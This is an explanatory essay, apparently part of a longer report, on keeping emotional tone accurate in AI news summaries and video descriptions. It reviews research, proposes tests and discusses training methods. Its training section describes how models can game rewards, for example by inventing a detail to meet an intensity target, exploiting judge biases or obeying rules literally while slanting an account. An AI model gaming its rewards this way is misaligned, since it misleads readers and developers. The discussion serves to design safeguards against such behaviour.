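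In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) made the most thorough attempt to match a summary's tone to the original's. They tried to preserve moral language, the words journalists and their sources use to judge events. In one example, an article quotes campaigners harshly condemning an American climate plan. A summary saying that they "criticized" the plan would be accurate but much weaker.

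The study used 400 news articles in which people had already marked about 45,000 events, 21% of them as morally charged. Three models summarised 60 of these articles in up to 200 words, following five sets of instructions. The researchers then chose the best model, Llama-3-70B, for human evaluation. Crowd workers highlighted the passages they thought were morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts rated summaries of 24 articles and explained their preferences.

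| Instruction | Marked words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) | Expert comments noting added moral framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| List the moral words, then keep them | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Keep the words a trained classifier picked | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |
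| Keep the words people had marked | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |

The classifier's list worked best overall. It improved the crowd rating by only a quarter of a point, but that gain was statistically significant, and scores on automated checks of factual accuracy barely changed. The experts rated all four special instructions above the ordinary one, but there were too few articles to distinguish reliably among the four.

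Keeping more charged words did not by itself make a summary better. The summaries based on people's own markings kept the most, but the crowd rated them no higher than the classifier's. Across articles, the number of charged words kept did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings. Liscio and colleagues suspect that trying to fit in too many of these words can leave too little room for an article's main points.

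Their last column suggests that trying to fix flattening with a short instruction is risky. When the researchers simply asked the model to preserve moral framing, or let it choose the words, it sometimes added moral language to neutral passages. An instruction to "preserve the emotion" might well lead a model to use the word "brutal" when describing the protest clip.

Quotation seems to be a safer way to keep moral force because it also shows who made the judgement. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the morally charged words. Ordinary summaries included about one quotation each, while those based on the classifier's list included more than three. But the method also kept journalists' own loaded words, which would still need attribution, and it may preserve moral force without preserving emotional intensity.

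### Captioning video with emotion

Researchers in emotional video captioning train models to name the emotion that a video conveys. Their main dataset, EmVidCap, has 1,897 videos with about 20 captions each. For some videos, annotators added emotional expressions to plain captions, so the dataset includes sentences such as "A man is peeling and eating a banana happily."

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Emotional Video Captioning via Affective Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning*, report better results on this dataset than earlier systems, including 82.3% on a measure called emotion-word accuracy:

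accuracy = correct emotion words ÷ (correct emotion words + wrong emotion words + captions with no emotion word)

This measure penalizes a caption with no emotion word as much as a caption with one wrong emotion word, so guessing an emotion can't lower a model's score. "A woman keeps hold of the coffin when the bearers try to lift it" would count as a failure because it names no emotion. Using this measure for news would train a model to attach an emotion to every clip, including those that show none.

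*FACE-net* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for news. It recognises that videos differ in how much emotion their captions should contain. The researchers classed 35% of the videos in one dataset as leaning towards emotion, 21% as leaning towards fact and the rest as balanced, based mainly on how often people used emotion words. They argue that earlier systems applied the same compromise to every video, which is much like having a slope below 1. Their system estimates how far each video leans and adjusts the caption accordingly.

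The same team's *Towards Accurate Emotion-Attributed Video Captioning via Fine-grained Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (2026) describes a system that links each emotion to a visible cause. Looking for the cause helps avoid the mistake made by an earlier system, which called footage of a destroyed building "interesting". But a visible cause is weaker evidence than a visible reaction, as the example of the man in front of the collapsed house shows.

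### A test suite

A developer could combine the calibration exercise above with three tests, covering the user's influence, the protesters' cause, and the evidence for each emotional claim.

#### The same clip for different users

Testers give the model the protest clip with the same request each time and change only what the user says about himself. In one version he adds nothing. In the others he says that the press is hounding a good officer, that a thug attacked his sister, or that he is grieving. Because a model's wording varies at random, testers need perhaps 20 descriptions for each version, and should count a difference between versions only if it is larger than the usual variation within one.

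*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) has a suitable measure, called affective shift. It is the intensity of each emotion in an answer when the model has a particular detail about the user, minus the intensity when it doesn't. The measure uses a word list, so it would probably miss a change from "pushes" to "contact". Testers should therefore also compare the verbs and check whether the push and the screams appear in every version. They should remove any condolences before scoring.

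#### The same protest for different causes

The second test is based on an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, who showed everyone the same protest video and varied only the stated cause. Participants played jurors in a lawsuit over whether the police had been right to break up the protest, as Kahan explains in *I see "They Saw a Protest"*. Testers could give a model the same clip with different captions, saying that the march is for or against abortion, or for or against immigration. The description should name the cause, but changing the caption shouldn't turn a "push" into a "scuffle" or a "crowd" into a "mob".

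Changing only the caption works if the placards are unreadable and the chants unclear. Otherwise testers have to edit the picture and sound, or find two real clips of very similar events. Edited clips may contain flaws that affect the model, and real clips never match exactly, so it makes sense to use both. Famous footage is unsuitable because the model may recognise it and ignore the new caption.

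Developers who train a model to match a panel's ratings should hide the marchers' cause from the panel as well. If panel members rate the push as more serious when they like the marchers, the model will learn to do the same.

#### Evidence for every emotional claim

For the third test, testers split a description into single claims and look for evidence for each claim that involves emotion. "People scream" requires screams on the soundtrack, and "in terror" requires evidence beyond the screams. "She did nothing" must come from a speaker, and "brutal" is acceptable only inside a quotation. If the model gave the time at which each piece of evidence appears, testers could check claims faster and catch invented evidence more easily.

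Scoring each claim separately is also more reliable than giving the whole text one mark. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), AI judges did much better on summaries of conversations when they scored each point separately. The second-best method gave the whole summary the score of its least faithful point. That method suits descriptions of violent footage, where one invented detail can cause most of the harm.

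Checking for unsupported claims doesn't reveal omissions, so testers also need a list of things the description must include. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) scores summaries separately for faithfulness and for coverage of the important points. For the protest clip, the list would include the push, the fall and the screams. People should write this list from the footage, since a model that missed the screams would leave them off the list too.

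A model that wrote "people react" for every clip would pass the tests of different users and different causes, and it would make no unsupported claims. It would fail the check for required events and the calibration exercise, where its slope would be zero. The suite should also include calm clips in which nothing goes wrong, to catch models that describe drama where there is none, and clips like the one of the man in front of the collapsed house, where the facts are grave but nobody shows much emotion.

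### Training options and how a model could game them

Better tests alone won't change how a model writes. To change that, developers could train the model on paired examples, reward accuracy and intensity separately, or give it written rules. Training tends to produce whatever behavior scores well most easily, which may not be what the developer wanted, so developers need to check each method for shortcuts.

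#### Paired examples

Paired examples give a model the same content in more than one tone, so that it learns which version is right or how to turn one into another. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) had five models rewrite Wikipedia passages in 11 tones, including anger, fear and sarcasm, and trained a small Llama model to convert passages from one tone to another. In a tenth of the training examples, the original and requested tones were the same, so the model also learned to leave a passage unchanged, which would be useful in a news summariser.

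However, the wording changed a great deal during conversion. When the model converted text written by people to another emotion and back, the result scored only 5.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the original, though the untrained model scored 1.3. New wording can preserve the facts, but in a description of a protest, a single verb can change who seems to be at fault.

If the two descriptions in each training pair differ only by an emotive word such as "tragically", the model will likely learn to convey emotion by adding such words. The descriptions should differ in observable detail instead. For example, one might say that people scream, and the other that they scream for several seconds while a man shouts in a breaking voice. The plainer description should be the right answer for some clips, or the model may learn to prefer the longer one.

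#### Separate rewards for accuracy and intensity

Wang and colleagues trained their captioning system to predict both the human caption and the emotions in the video. Adding the emotion goal raised emotion-word accuracy from 79.6% to 82.3% and made the captions more like the human ones. The human captions in this dataset nearly always contain an emotion word, so the two goals may conflict more in news, where captions may use fewer of them.

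Adding a reward for accuracy to one for matching the target emotional intensity can encourage a model to invent details. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that are supported, minus 0.1 for each point by which the description misses the target intensity. An accurate but flat description of the protest clip makes ten claims, all supported, but is 3 points too weak, so it earns 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Another version replaces one claim with an invented child in the woman's arms and is only 1 point too weak. It earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training would favour the invention.

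Developers can prevent this by giving no reward to a description with an unsupported emotional claim, and scoring intensity only after a description passes that check. The model might then learn to claim very little, so it also needs a reward for covering the required events.

Even an honest model may flatten its descriptions under this kind of reward. If it can't tell whether a clip deserves a 2 or an 8 because it missed the screams, it can avoid the largest errors by writing at about 5. Its slope will then be low even though nothing in its training favoured a restrained style. The remedy is to improve how well the model perceives the footage. Weakening the training penalty on emotional words, as Krasitskii and colleagues proposed, wouldn't help the model tell which clips need those words.

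A model can also learn to exploit errors in the judge that scores the emotional intensity of its descriptions. If the judge overrates words such as "harrowing", training will make them more common without making the descriptions more faithful. Developers should therefore use a different judge for the final tests, along with human readers.

#### Written rules

Written rules take the least work, and people outside the company can read and criticise them. A developer can put the rules in the model's instructions, or have an AI judge use them to grade answers during training. For footage, the rules might require the model to say who shows each emotion, describe how they show it, and use evaluative words only in quotations.

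A model can follow such rules literally and still slant its account. If it may not write "brutal", it can write "an act that many would call brutal" without saying who would. A rule that such judgments must come from a real speaker in the footage would stop that, but the model could still quote only the angriest one. If the rules require caution, it may add "appears to" to every statement, even one about a plainly visible push. Too little caution is also common, since at most 10% of the artwork descriptions in the study by Nagarajan signalled any uncertainty.

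General rules are riskier than specific ones. Asking for compassion can reward agreement with the user, and in the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, the model added moral framing of its own when instructed only to preserve what was there. An instruction like "Say how long the screaming lasts" leaves less room for either problem, and anyone with the clip can check the answer.
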